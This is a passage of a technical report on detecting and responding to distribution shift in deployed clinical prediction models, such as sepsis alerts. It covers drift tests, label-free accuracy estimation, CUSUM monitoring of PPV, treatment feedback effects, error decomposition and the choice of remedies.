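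When samples are very large, a statistical test can flag a shift too small to matter. In an example from du Pisanie and colleagues, the share of men among 100,000 bank customers rises from 50% to 50.5%. The test gives a p-value of 0.15%, although hardly anyone would consider the change important.

Testing variables separately also misses changes in how they combine. Suppose as many patients have a fever as before, and as many have low blood pressure, but far more have both. Each variable's distribution is unchanged, so the tests detect no shift, even though many more patients on the ward look septic.

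The hospital can run these tests if the builder gives it the percentiles of each variable in the training data. The builder can run them too, but only if the hospital regularly sends it the same figures for recent patients.

### The population stability index

Banks usually summarise a change in a variable with the population stability index. The analyst divides the variable into bands and compares the share of people in each band. If q is a band's reference share and P its recent share, then

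PSI = sum over bands of (P − q) × ln(P / q).

By custom, an index below 0.1 means no substantial change, 0.1 to 0.25 a small change, and anything higher a substantial one.

Suppose that 50% of the patients in the training data were under 50, 30% were between 50 and 70, and 20% were older. At the hospital, the shares are 40%, 30% and 30%. The youngest group adds (0.40 − 0.50) × ln(0.40/0.50), or 0.022, to the population stability index. The middle group adds nothing, and the oldest adds (0.30 − 0.20) × ln(0.30/0.20), or 0.041. The total is about 0.06, below the usual alert level of 0.1.

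The oldest group has nevertheless grown by half. If the risk of sepsis is 1%, 3% and 10% in the three bands, the expected number of cases per 1,000 patients rises from 34 to 43. The model may still predict well if it has learned the risks of older patients correctly, but the hospital cannot tell from the index whether it has.

The customary cut-offs also ignore sample size. Du Pisanie and colleagues give a simple way to find a cut-off that takes it into account:

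1. Draw as many imaginary patients as there are in the recent sample, using the reference shares as probabilities.
2. Calculate the index for them.
3. Repeat this thousands of times and sort the results.
4. Use the value that only 5% of the results exceed as the cut-off.

With three bands, this gives a cut-off of about 0.06 for 100 patients and 0.006 for 1,000. An index of 0.06 is therefore borderline evidence of a change among 100 patients and overwhelming evidence among 1,000. Even overwhelming evidence of a change does not show that the change matters. The simulation needs only the reference shares and the number of recent patients, so a hospital can run it without seeing the training records.

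Whether a shift is flagged can depend on the measure used. Du Pisanie and colleagues propose an alternative based on effect sizes, which weights each band's change by its reference share and treats a result above 0.1 as practically significant. The age example scores 0.15, so it fails this test despite passing the other. Another measure, the overlap, adds up the smaller of the two shares in each band. In the age example it is 0.4 + 0.3 + 0.2, or 90%, which a hospital committee may find easier to interpret than either index.

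The stability index becomes infinite if a band is empty in one sample but not in the other, so analysts have to merge very small bands. They also can't tell from the index whether the people have changed or only the measurements. In the banking example, a new lender checks everyone's credit for marketing, which adds an enquiry to every customer's file without making anyone a worse risk. In a hospital, a new lactate analyser can change the readings when the patients haven't changed. Either firm can calculate the index from the other's band shares.

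### When the model fails and its inputs stay the same

No input test can detect pure concept shift. For example, a crude hypothetical sepsis model flags every patient in the oldest of three age bands. In the model's first year, a hospital treats 1,000 patients, 200 of them in that band. Seventy patients develop sepsis, 60 of them in the oldest band. The model correctly classifies those 60 and the 790 younger patients without sepsis, so its accuracy is 85% and its sensitivity is 60/70, or 86%.

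The next year, a vaccine protects many older patients while a new infection spreads among younger ones. The age shares are the same and 70 patients again develop sepsis, but only 30 of them are in the oldest band. The model now correctly flags 30 patients and correctly leaves 760 unflagged. Accuracy falls to 79% and sensitivity to 43%, but the stability index is exactly zero. A test on the model's output would also detect no change, because the model still flags 200 patients.

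In a less artificial case from *Causal Parametric Drift Simulation*, the simulated model's positive predictive value fell from 0.78 to below 0.70, and none of the monitors gave a reliable signal. A hospital that relies on input tests alone can therefore miss a serious failure, however often it runs them.

### Testing all the variables together

Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) can detect changes in combinations of variables. It uses a kernel, a formula that gives each pair of patients a similarity between 0 and 1. A common choice is

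k(x, x′) = exp(−‖x − x′‖² / σ),

where ‖x − x′‖ is the distance between two patients across all their variables, on a common scale, and σ is usually the median distance between patients. The test then compares average similarities:

MMD² = average k(old, old′) + average k(new, new′) − 2 × average k(old, new).

If the two samples come from the same population, an old patient resembles a new patient about as much as another old patient, so MMD² is close to zero. To get a p-value, the analyst shuffles the labels "old" and "new" many times, recalculates MMD² each time, and finds how often the shuffled value is at least as large as the original.

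This test would detect that fever and low blood pressure now occur together more often. But it loses power when there are very many variables, and the number of patient pairs grows with the square of the sample size, reaching about two million for two samples of 1,000 patients each.

The analyst can also compare the samples by training a classifier to tell them apart. The analyst labels reference patients 0 and recent patients 1, trains the classifier on half of them, and tests it on the other half. If the groups are of equal size and nothing has changed, it should be right about 50% of the time. With 1,000 test patients, chance alone would usually give between 47% and 53%, so an accuracy of 58% would be strong evidence of a shift. The classifier can also pick out the patients who look most typical of the new data, which helps staff find the cause. However, it will use any difference between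 the groups, even an irrelevant one. If the hospital renames a ward code, the classifier may tell old patients from new ones perfectly even though the patients themselves have not changed.

Both methods normally need individual patient records from both samples in one place. The hospital can use them on its own to compare current patients with those from its silent run. Comparing the hospital's patients with the training data would require one of the two firms to send its records to the other, which privacy law and commercial secrecy make difficult.

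### Testing the model's scores

A hospital can also ignore the inputs and check whether the distribution of the model's scores has changed. This is called black box shift detection because it does not require access to the model's internals. For a sepsis model, the hospital can compare earlier and recent scores with the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, or simply compare the share of patients above the alert threshold in each period. The surge in Epic's sepsis alerts at the start of the pandemic was a signal of this kind.

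Tests on the model's scores are less likely to react to changes in inputs that barely affect the model. However, they can miss changes whose effects on the score cancel out, for example if patients become older but arrive at an earlier stage of illness. The hospital should use one score per patient, such as the highest, because treating repeated scores as separate patients would make chance differences look significant.

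When the mix of patients changes, the number of alerts should change too. A risk-adjusted cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart allows for this by comparing each output with what the hospital would expect for a similar patient. Luis, Scarsbrook and colleagues (2026) used such charts in *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)* to monitor two commercial chest X-ray products, adjusting for age and sex. Each chart tested for a doubling or halving of the odds of a positive finding. If p is the expected probability of a positive output, a chart that tests for a doubling adds ln(2/(1 + p)) for each positive and subtracts ln(1 + p) for each negative, and its total never falls below zero. When p is 10%, a positive adds 0.60 and a negative subtracts only 0.10, so a cluster of unexpected positives raises the total quickly. The team set the alarm level by simulating 5,000 runs without drift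 and choosing a limit that about 5% of them crossed.

The hospital can do all this with its own early scores as the reference. To compare its scores with the builder's, it needs a histogram of the builder's scores from the exact version it uses. After local training, the builder's histogram describes a different model, so the hospital has to make its own.

### How well the tests work

*Failing Loudly* (Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton, 2018) is the classic comparison of tests for detecting distribution shift. The researchers altered sets of images of handwritten digits and everyday objects in many ways, such as adding noise, rotating the images or removing one class, and measured how often each test detected the change.

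| Test | 10 images | 100 images | 1,000 images | 10,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each raw input separately | 3% | 36% | 54% | 72% |
| Model outputs separately | 19% | 47% | 70% | 79% |
| MMD on compressed inputs | 20% | 43% | 61% | not run |
| Classifier | 1% | 21% | 51% | 67% |

Testing the model's outputs worked best overall, which suits a hospital that has bought a model because it can always see the scores. The classifier did badly with 100 images or fewer. Small shifts were hard for every method to detect, and even the output test caught only 40% of them with 1,000 images. These images are very different from patient records, but later medical studies have also found that detection depends on sample size.

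In *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data*, Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues (2024) used 239,235 chest X-rays from a hospital system near Toronto. Their main test, which applied MMD to a combination of compressed images and model outputs, detected the arrival of COVID-19 after a delay. The model's average AUROC across 14 findings stayed stable, so monitoring AUROC alone would have missed an obvious change in patients. Missing it may not have mattered, since the model still ranked patients about as well. But an average can hide larger changes for individual diseases. In a separate experiment that changed the mix of hospital sites, the average scores moved by less than 3%, while results for individual diseases moved more.

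The test's sensitivity also varied between groups. With 4,000 images in each sample, it detected a 5% enrichment with patients aged 18 to 35, but detected enrichment with patients aged 65 or over only at 30%, and with male patients only at 40%. With 500 images, it did not come close to detecting the enrichment with male patients at any level. The team could not explain the difference between groups. Older patients have a high risk of sepsis, so a test that is slow to detect an increase in older patients would be a poor choice for monitoring a sepsis alert. A hospital should therefore try its chosen test on artificial shifts in the groups it cares about before relying on it.

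Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts*, studied a model that predicted whether patients would die within two weeks. They used hospital records, which are closer to a sepsis model's data, from 143,049 patients at seven Toronto hospitals. In trials on artificial shifts, MMD applied to the model's outputs was the best detector.

The detector found no shift when two hospitals upgraded to a high-sensitivity troponin test, although such an equipment change might be expected to disrupt a model. It did detect a shift when a hospital changed how many tests it ordered for BNP, a marker of heart failure, and D-dimer, a marker of blood clots. These changes were harmful for some patients, with AUROC falling by 0.12 among those with respiratory disease. A builder that warned only about new analysers would have missed this harmful change in ordering.

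The results also depended on the time window. The detector found no shift over the pandemic as a whole, but with a rolling 14-day window it found one in April 2020, during the first wave. A long window gives the test more patients but can dilute a short, sharp change. Small hospitals have little choice of window, because 14 days may bring them only about 115 patients.

### Telling harmful shifts from harmless ones

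A test that detects every change in patients will also detect many that do no harm. Rabanser and colleagues found a statistically significant difference between the standard training and test images of handwritten sixes, though it did not hurt the model. *When to Trust a PFN* (2026) reports the same problem in four tabular datasets, including one on readmission of patients with diabetes. The model's accuracy did not fall materially on any of them, yet MMD and four other standard detectors separated the old data from the new with an AUROC of at least 0.9. The paper's own test, which is designed to detect harm, also raised alarms on all four.

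One approach is to look for patients on whom equally plausible models disagree. *On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates* (2025) describes the Detectron test, which trains a second model to disagree with the deployed one on recent patients while still agreeing with it on the training data. If the second model can disagree much more often on recent patients than on ordinary ones, the training data are a poor guide to the recent patients, and the test flags the shift as harmful. The hospital needs the training data to run Detectron, and a builder is unlikely to allow that.

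Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025), in *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels*, designed a test called D3M to remove that need. It has three steps:

1. The builder trains the model with a final layer that represents many plausible versions of itself instead of one.
2. The builder repeatedly draws samples of ordinary patients, finds the version that disagrees most with the main model on each sample, and stores the disagreement rates.
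3. The hospital calculates the same rate for its recent patients and raises an alarm if it exceeds, say, 95% of the stored rates.

Nguyen's team compared D3M with other tests on three shifts known to harm a model. The table gives the share of trials in which each test raised an alarm, using 50 cases and a target false-alarm rate of 10%.

| Test | Heart disease data from other hospitals | Newly collected photographs | Tissue slides from other hospitals |
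|---|---|---|---|
| Black box shift detection | 46% | 12% | 87% |
| MMD (learned kernel) | 27% | 5% | 69% |
| Classifier | 98% | 4% | 59% |
| Detectron | 82% | 83% | 96% |
| D3M | 69% | 74% | 99% |

The disagreement tests were the only ones that did reasonably well on all three datasets, though D3M's results on the heart disease data had a standard deviation of 33 percentage points across repeated runs. The classifier was nearly perfect on the heart disease data and almost useless on the photographs, so a builder should not choose a test based on one dataset. *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods* (2026) reports that studies of drift detectors use incompatible measures and oversimplified artificial data, which makes their rankings hard to compare.

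The more useful trial for a hospital used records from general medical wards. Nguyen's team trained a model to predict death within 14 days on patients from before 2018, then ran it on later patients. Its performance barely changed, and D3M raised few false alarms compared with the other tests. The team also trained a model on patients aged 18 to 52 and applied it to increasingly older groups. Performance fell clearly, and all the tests raised alarms.

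D3M uses only inputs, so it can miss pure concept shift, and its guarantees depend on assumptions about the shift. It also works only with models trained by gradient descent, such as neural networks. The second version of Epic's sepsis model is an ensemble of decision trees, so Epic could not add D3M without redesigning the model. Detectron works with decision trees but requires the training data. A hospital therefore cannot run either test on the best-known sepsis model without substantial help from Epic.

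### Estimating accuracy without outcomes

Some methods go further and estimate how accurate the model now is. *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) proposes one called average thresholded confidence. Suppose a model is correct on 90% of the cases in a labelled test set. The builder finds the confidence level that the model exceeds on 90% of those cases. If the model exceeds that level for only 82% of a hospital's patients, its estimated accuracy there is 82%. The hospital needs only the threshold from the builder and the model's confidence scores for its own patients.

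This simple method can work very well on new photographs of familiar kinds of object, where its estimates were off by an average of 0.8 percentage points, compared with 6.0 for an estimate based on the model's average confidence. But when the new data contained subtypes absent from training, such as unfamiliar breeds of animal, its average errors were between 7 and 18 points across four datasets. A hospital whose patients differ in kind from the builder's has the greatest need for a reliable estimate, but it would be in this second situation.

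Overall accuracy is also a poor measure of a sepsis model. If 3% of patients have sepsis, a model that never raises an alert is 97% accurate. *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models* (2026) introduces MOVAL, a tool that accounts for this imbalance, and reports that it cut the error in estimates of classification accuracy by 36.4% compared with earlier methods. The paper presents MOVAL as an aid to monitoring, not a guarantee of safety.

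No refinement can make these estimates reliable for every shift. Accuracy depends on how often patients with given inputs have the disease, P(Y|X), but unlabelled data show only the mix of inputs, P(X). Garg and colleagues prove that an arbitrary model's accuracy at the new site can be determined only if the old data, the new inputs and the assumptions about the shift together allow only one P(Y|X).

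For example, a model might flag every patient with high lactate. At the builder's hospital, 230 of 1,000 patients have high lactate. At the new hospital, 260 of 1,000 do, and nobody yet knows which patients have sepsis. The extra 30 could reflect covariate shift, where the risk of sepsis at each lactate level is the same as before. They could equally reflect prevalence shift, where patients with sepsis look the same as before but there are twice as many of them.

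| Per 1,000 patients | Builder's hospital | New hospital, covariate shift | New hospital, prevalence shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients flagged | 230 | 260 | 260 |
| Flagged patients with sepsis | 40 | 45 | 80 |
| Missed sepsis cases | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| PPV | 17% | 17% | 31% |
| Accuracy | 80% | 78% | 80% |

The inputs and scores at the new hospital are identical in both cases, so any method that uses only these must give the same answer in both and be wrong in at least one. Data from more unlabelled patients would not help, because the two cases would still look alike. If concept shift is also possible, the range of possible answers is even wider, and possibly none of the flagged patients have sepsis.

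Knowledge from outside the data can narrow down which kind of shift has occurred. Covariate shift is a reasonable assumption if the hospital has just taken over a nursing home's patients, but not if an outbreak is under way. The hospital usually knows about such events before the builder does, so a builder that estimates accuracy remotely should ask about them before reporting a figure.

Other methods estimate errors one case at a time. *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* (2024) uses a second model to predict the main model's errors and calibrates the alarm level to limit false alarms. The method worked on real datasets with several kinds of shift, but the error predictor is trained on old outcomes and can go out of date along with the main model.

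Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026) combine a small number of true outcomes with many machine-generated labels in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*. Their method can limit false alarms without any assumption about the shift. For a sepsis model, getting the true outcomes would require clinicians to review some patients' records by hand, which only the hospital can arrange.

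### Sharing reference statistics without patient records

Most of these tests do not require either firm to share patient records. The builder can calculate a summary of its training or calibration data once and include it with the model.

| Test | What the builder can supply in place of records |
|---|---|
| Kolmogorov–Smirnov | Percentiles of each variable and the number of patients |
| Population stability index | Limits of each band and the share of patients in it |
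| MMD | Averages of an agreed list of features, as an approximation |
| Classifier | No simple substitute |
| Test on scores | Histogram of scores from the version supplied |
| D3M | Stored disagreement rates, built into the model |
| Average thresholded confidence | The confidence threshold |

For 34 variables with ten bands each, the stability index needs only 340 shares, few enough for a small spreadsheet. The builder should also give each variable's share of blank entries and state how it selected the patients, because otherwise a hospital could mistake a difference between emergency visits and ward stays for a shift. The AI Act may not require the builder to supply any of this, so a hospital that wants it should ask before buying.

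The hospital can send the builder the same summaries for its recent patients, say once a month. The builder can then compare hospitals, which no single hospital can do. A fall in lactate values at one hospital is probably caused by a local analyser, while a fall on the same day at 50 hospitals that share a record system is probably caused by a software update. The hospital would then know whether to call its laboratory or its supplier.

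Summaries can still reveal something about individuals if a band contains only one or two people. Subasri and colleagues withheld patient counts of ten or fewer for this reason. A hospital can merge small bands before sending them, but the builder then misses changes in rare groups. Band shares also don't show how variables combine, so a builder that receives only these cannot detect a shift in those combinations.

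A pooled reference is convenient but can hide differences between hospitals. *Agent-Based Output Drift Detection for Breast Cancer Response Prediction* (2025) simulated shifts across several sites, and a single central monitor detected 55% of them. Its F1 score, which combines missed shifts and false alarms into one number between 0 and 1, was 0.67, compared with 0.77 for monitors that used each site's own reference. The builder's figures are therefore most useful before launch, when the hospital has no history with the model. After a few months, the hospital's own data should become the main reference for changes over time.

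The FAMOS trial shows how two organisations can share monitoring. Luis and colleagues, some of whom work for the company that supplies the monitoring platform, installed it at two large National Health Service trusts in Britain. Each trust processed its X-rays on its own network and sent only aggregated results to a central dashboard. The trial used past images and tested whether the monitoring was feasible, not whether it prevented harm. At the first trust, the products' outputs were stable for most findings, and the unusual images mostly had quality problems that staff could fix.

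At the second trust, the platform deleted the raw monitoring data after 30 days, before the researchers had extracted them, so the researchers could not report input or output drift there. Short retention protects patients, but a hospital that deletes its records without saving summaries loses the baseline it needs to detect the next change.

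## After an alarm: measuring harm, finding the cause and responding

An alarm based on a model's inputs or scores shows that something has changed, but not whether the model now makes more mistakes. The hospital can measure mistakes only once it knows which patients developed sepsis. It then has to judge when the evidence is strong enough to act on, find the cause and choose a response.

### Tracking errors as outcomes arrive

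A hospital that tests a model's error rate every week until something looks wrong will eventually get a false alarm. *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (Podkopaev and Ramdas, 2021) shows this with an ordinary confidence bound designed to be wrong 10% of the time. The bound stayed within that rate when it was checked once, but was soon wrong more often than that when it was rechecked as data came in. Methods for continuous monitoring therefore have to allow for repeated checks.

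A CUSUM chart can track a model's PPV as well as its scores. Suppose an alert had a PPV of 20% in the silent run, and the hospital will tolerate 15%. For each alert, staff record y = 1 if the patient developed sepsis and y = 0 if not, and update a running total C:

C_new = max(0, C_old + 0.15 − y).

Each false alert adds 0.15 to a running total, and each correct one subtracts 0.85. At a PPV of 20%, the total falls by an average of 0.05 per alert, so it stays near zero. At a PPV of 10%, it rises by an average of 0.05 per alert until it crosses a limit and triggers an investigation. A lower limit detects a fall in PPV sooner but causes more false alarms, as these approximate averages show.

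| Alarm limit | Alerts needed to detect a fall in PPV to 10% | Alerts between false alarms if PPV stays at 20% |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 80 | 1,200 |
| 10 | 180 | 50,000 |

With 300 alerts a year, a limit of 5 would detect the fall in about three months and raise a false alarm every four years. A limit of 10 would take seven months but almost never raise a false alarm. A small hospital should probably choose the lower limit, since one unnecessary investigation every four years does less harm than four more months with a failing model.

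Podkopaev and Ramdas offer a stricter guarantee. Their test works with any measure of error that has a fixed maximum, and makes no assumption about the kind of shift:

1. Measure the error rate on a reference sample with known outcomes, and calculate an upper confidence bound for it.
2. Add the largest increase the hospital will tolerate.
3. After each new outcome, update the average error since launch and calculate a lower confidence bound that remains valid however often anyone checks it.
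4. Raise an alarm when the lower bound exceeds the total from step 2.

If the true increase never exceeds the tolerance, the chance of ever raising an alarm stays below a level the hospital sets, such as 5%. In one test on altered images of handwritten digits, the only change that consistently harmed the model was moving the digit within the image, which to a human eye was arguably the mildest. Measuring outcomes can therefore correct people's guesses about which shifts matter.

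The guarantee makes the test slow. In one simulation, 1,000 reference cases gave an upper bound about 2.5 percentage points above the measured error. With a measured error of 10% and a tolerance of 5 points, the alarm threshold would be 17.5%, so the test would probably never detect a lasting rise to 16%. The test is also slow to detect sudden failures because it averages errors since launch. If a model errs on 10% of its first 1,000 patients and 30% after that, the average takes another 600 patients to reach 17.5%.

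Starting a new test at every time point fixes the second problem but weakens the guarantee. At a 1% false-alarm level, this approach guarantees only that false alarms will be at least 100 observations apart on average. Larger failures are easier to catch under any of these schemes, and *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) shows that the expected detection delay shrinks as the rise in error grows.

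All these methods need true outcomes, but the prediction-powered method of Zhang, Cai and colleagues needs fewer of them because it uses a small reviewed sample to correct machine-made labels. Suppose a second model labels 2,000 patients, and its labels imply that the sepsis alert was wrong for 8% of them. Clinicians review 100 other patients and find the alert wrong for 14%, while the second model's labels for the same 100 imply 9%. The machine labels understate the error rate by 5 percentage points, so the corrected estimate is 13%.

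### When successful treatment makes a model look worse

Even complete and accurate outcome records can mislead, because useful alerts change outcomes. Suppose that 200 of 1,000 patients who trigger an alert would develop sepsis without early treatment. If staff respond to the alerts and prevent 50 of those cases, the hospital records only 150, and the measured PPV falls from 20% to 15% even though the model identified the same patients. On the CUSUM chart above, the total would no longer tend to fall. It would cross the limit of 10 after about 840 alerts on average, and the hospital would investigate the model because its alerts had helped staff prevent sepsis.

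Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026), in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, call such treatments confounding medical interventions. They took a published model and simulated clinicians treating some of the patients it flagged. The measured AUROC fell further when clinicians treated more often or the treatment worked better, even though the model had not changed. In a second simulation, a 16-percentage-point rise in the treatment rate made the measured sensitivity about 40% lower than its true value and the measured PPV about 65% lower.

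For sepsis, alerts can also cause the opposite distortion by prompting staff to order cultures and antibiotics, which can add recorded cases. Wong, Currey and colleagues report that sepsis rates at their four health systems stayed in line with past rates after version 2 went live. This is mildly reassuring, but all four had already been using version 1's alerts, and the two distortions could have cancelled out.

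Ansari and colleagues review several remedies. The most direct is to withhold alerts for randomly chosen patients and measure the model's performance on those patients. To estimate a PPV of 20% to within 5 points, the hospital would have to withhold about 246 alerts. If early treatment prevents a quarter of cases, as in the example, about 12 of those patients would develop sepsis that an alert could have prevented. Withholding alerts is hard to justify once staff rely on them, and the hospital would have to do it repeatedly to keep monitoring the model.

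A hospital could instead track deaths or other patient outcomes, but these also depend on the season, whether staff act on the alerts and whether they have an effective treatment. The hospital could also add treatment to the model as an input, but that works only if the model includes everything that influences both treatment and outcome, which prediction models rarely do. It can even make predictions worse, because a model may learn that patients on antibiotics are at higher risk and so predict more sepsis in the patients whom treatment protects.

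Statisticians can also weight untreated patients to represent similar treated ones. If staff give early treatment to 80% of a certain kind of flagged patient, each untreated one counts five times. In *Monitoring the performance of machine learning algorithms that induce feedback loops*, Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2023), half of whom worked at the FDA, built CUSUM charts on this idea for a model that predicts unplanned readmission. In their simulations, a chart that ignored treatment detected the shift fastest when it affected every patient, but was among the slowest in some other cases. The most powerful charts checked whether the predicted risks were overconfident in any subgroup, which needs no such weighting. The weighting fails when staff treat every flagged patient, because there are no untreated patients left to represent them, and this becomes more likely as the model improves.

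Ansari and colleagues object that this approach assumes the treatment was new when the model arrived, and that it detects a change without measuring its size. They propose to estimate how many cases the model prevents and add them back:

corrected PPV = measured PPV + (cases prevented per patient) / (share of patients flagged).

Suppose a hospital has 10,000 patients and its model flags 1,000. Staff gave 300 patients early treatment before the model was introduced and now give it to 800. If early treatment prevents one case for every ten patients treated, the extra 500 treatments prevent 50 cases, or 0.005 per hospital patient. The corrected PPV is 0.15 + 0.005/0.10 = 0.20, which is the true figure.

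The correction depends heavily on the assumed benefit of treatment. If early treatment prevents only one case for every twenty patients treated, the corrected PPV is 17.5%. Estimating that benefit from hospital records requires the untestable assumption that no unrecorded factor influences both who gets treated and who falls ill. So far the evidence for the method comes from simulations. The method also applies only to models that make one prediction per patient and influence care only through alerts, whereas Epic's sepsis model rescores every patient every 15 minutes.

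For now, a hospital can at least record how often staff treat flagged patients early. If positive predictive value (PPV) falls while that rate rises, the alert may be helping, but if treatment hasn't changed, a real failure is more likely.

### Splitting a rise in errors into causes

Suppose the error rate of a hospital's model rises from 7% to 11%. Once the hospital is confident that the errors are real, it can ask how many come from a different mix of patients and how many from a change in how the inputs relate to the outcome.

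| | Share of patients before | Share now | Error rate before | Error rate now |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 65 | 80% | 60% | 5% | 5% |
| 65 and over | 20% | 40% | 15% | 20% |
| All patients | 100% | 100% | 7% | 11% |

With the new mix of patients and the old error rates, the overall rate would be 0.6 × 5% + 0.4 × 15%, or 9%. The changed mix then explains 2 points of the rise, and the changed link explains the other 2. But the analyst could also start with the link. With the old mix and the new error rates, the overall rate would be 8%, so the link would explain 1 point and the mix 3. Both calculations are correct. They differ because the model got worse for older patients just as their share of patients doubled, so part of the rise comes from the two changes together.

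*Why did the Model Fail?* (Zhang, Singh and colleagues, 2022) resolves this with the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint result among its contributors. It averages each cause's contribution over every possible order of the causes. *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky, 2023) instead measures the change in the link on a shared mix of patients, which gives most weight to kinds of patients common in both samples. In this example, the shared mix is 72% younger and 28% older patients.

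| Method | Points due to changed mix | Points due to changed link |
|---|---|---|
| Mix first | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Link first | 3.0 | 1.0 |
| Shapley value | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| Shared mix | 2.6 | 1.4 |

If a builder and a hospital want to use a split to settle an argument, they need to agree on the method before they see the results.

Cai and colleagues further divide the effect of the mix into two parts, because the remedies differ. One part comes from patients who were familiar from training but whose outcomes were hard to predict. The builder may be able to improve predictions for them by giving similar patients more weight in its existing data. The other part comes from patients who were rare or absent in training, for whom somebody has to collect new records. A changed link may call for new outcomes from the hospital, or for an extra input that explains the difference.

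The Shapley method can handle more than two causes, but it needs a diagram of which variables influence which. Zhang, Singh and colleagues point out that two different mechanisms can produce the same fall in performance, so data alone are not always enough to identify the cause. They tested the method on a model of deaths in intensive care, trained on hospitals in the American Midwest and applied to the South. To create a known shift, they removed older patients from the Midwestern data. The method attributed 29.5% of the increase in error to age. Adding data from older Midwestern patients then reduced the performance gap by 36.6%, and worked better than retraining on the merged data or on the 250 Southern patients alone.

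An average drop in accuracy can hide a much larger drop in one subgroup. In *Who experiences large model decay and why?*, Singh, Xia and colleagues (2025) moved a readmission model from an academic hospital to a safety-net hospital, which serves many poor and uninsured patients. Accuracy fell by 6.1% on average but by 15.4% in a subgroup containing 42% of the patients. Their method identified one variable, the number of earlier emergency visits, as a likely cause of changes in both the mix of patients and the link between patient data and readmission. The two hospitals' data teams had extracted this variable differently. After the researchers corrected the extraction, changes in the mix no longer caused a significant drop in any subgroup.

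Faults in data feeds are especially easy to misread. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) simulates a music service that predicts which customers will leave. Recorded activity can fall because customers listen less, or because a broken database link fills in zeros for people who are still listening. The broken link changes how zero activity relates to leaving, which looks just like concept shift. A standard method that assumes a changed population estimated the model's F1 score with an average error of 0.01 when behaviour had changed, but 0.16 when the link had broken. Assuming no change at all gave a smaller error in the broken-link case, 0.09. A method that assumes a recording fault did well when the link had broken but badly when behaviour had changed.

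A hospital should therefore check its data feeds before anyone retrains a model. *Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement* (Feng, Phillips and colleagues, 2022) recommends a diagram that hospitals already use to investigate other problems, which groups the possible causes of a failure under a few headings. For a sepsis alert, the headings might include data feeds, equipment, patients, treatment habits and software versions. The hospital can check most of these itself, but the builder may be the only one who knows what changed in the software.

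### What a split can show about fault

Splitting the extra errors by cause does not justify blaming the hospital for those that come from a change in its patients and the builder for the rest. If the builder sold the model for all adult inpatients but trained it on few people over 65, it could have foreseen that the model might do worse at a hospital with many older patients. The split would still attribute the extra errors there to the changed mix of patients.

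A change in the link between a model's inputs and the outcome doesn't show that the builder made a mistake. A new infection such as COVID-19 can change that link, and no builder could have trained for it. But if the link changed because doctors began ordering antibiotics earlier, the builder had chosen to use antibiotic orders as an input and could have foreseen the risk. The hospital knew about the new treatment policy and could have warned the builder.

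The comparison also requires the two firms to use the same definition of the outcome. Splitting the gap between Epic's own result for version 1 and Michigan's would count much of the difference in sepsis definitions as a changed link, even if the patients were identical.

Each firm holds half the data. The builder can share error rates and patient numbers for broad groups, as in the table above, without releasing any records. Cai and colleagues' method trains a classifier on individual patient records from both sites, so one firm would have to give the other access to its records. A comparison with the hospital's own silent run avoids this problem but cannot show whether the model suited the hospital in the first place.

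A split can rule out some explanations and guide the repair. To establish fault, the firms also need to know what each could have foreseen, what it told the other, and what it did after the first warning.

### Choosing a response

Written triggers can prevent a long argument about whether to act, if they are precise. *SMART*, a proposed format for documenting clinical AI, includes an example in which staff retest a model if its AUROC falls below 0.72 or prevalence shifts by more than 10%. For a hospital where 3% of patients have sepsis, the prevalence trigger could mean a change to 3.3% or to 13%. If the hospital has 3,000 encounters a year, the first reading would trigger a retest by chance in about one year out of three, while the second would hardly ever trigger one.

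The hospital's options depend on what the product lets it change.

| Response | What the hospital can do alone | What it needs from the builder |
|---|---|---|
| New threshold | Change the setting, often within hours | A setting it can change |
| Recalibration | Estimate the correction from its own outcomes | A way to apply the correction to the scores staff see |
| Retraining | Supply outcomes and, for some products, run the training | Training software or a new version |
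| Rollback | Decide to go back to the previous version | A previous version that still runs |
| Switching off | Stop the alerts at once | Nothing, if it controls the switch |

The quickest responses are the ones the hospital controls, but they often leave the cause in place. Raising the alert threshold can stop the excess alerts caused by a faulty lactate feed, but the model will also miss more patients until somebody repairs the feed.

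Retraining can do harm if the recorded outcomes are distorted. In the earlier example, staff prevented 50 cases by treating flagged patients. A model retrained on those records would underestimate the risk such patients face without treatment. It might then stop flagging them, and they would no longer get the treatment.

Retraining can also help some patients while harming others. Singh, Xia and colleagues took a model that predicted public health insurance coverage in Nebraska, applied it to Louisiana, and compared ways of repairing it. Retraining it for everyone raised the overall AUROC from 0.69 to 0.73 but left it at 0.42, worse than chance, in one subgroup. A repair limited to the affected people and variables reached 0.75 overall and 0.66 in that subgroup, though the subgroup estimates were imprecise. A builder with many customers faces the same problem on a larger scale. *TRACE* (2026)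 warns that a model retrained on shifted data can get worse for the original hospital's patients without anyone noticing, so a repair requested by one customer needs testing on the others' data too.

Switching the model off is sometimes the safest choice, as Michigan judged in April 2020, but it also ends any benefit from the alerts. In the earlier example, 1,000 alerts prevented 50 cases of sepsis. If concept shift halved the true PPV to 10% and treatment still prevented a quarter of the cases, 1,000 alerts would prevent 25. Turning the model off would then mean 25 more cases for every 1,000 alerts lost, unless nurses found those patients another way. If staff ignored the alerts or treated nobody sooner because of them, turning it off would do no harm and would save staff time.

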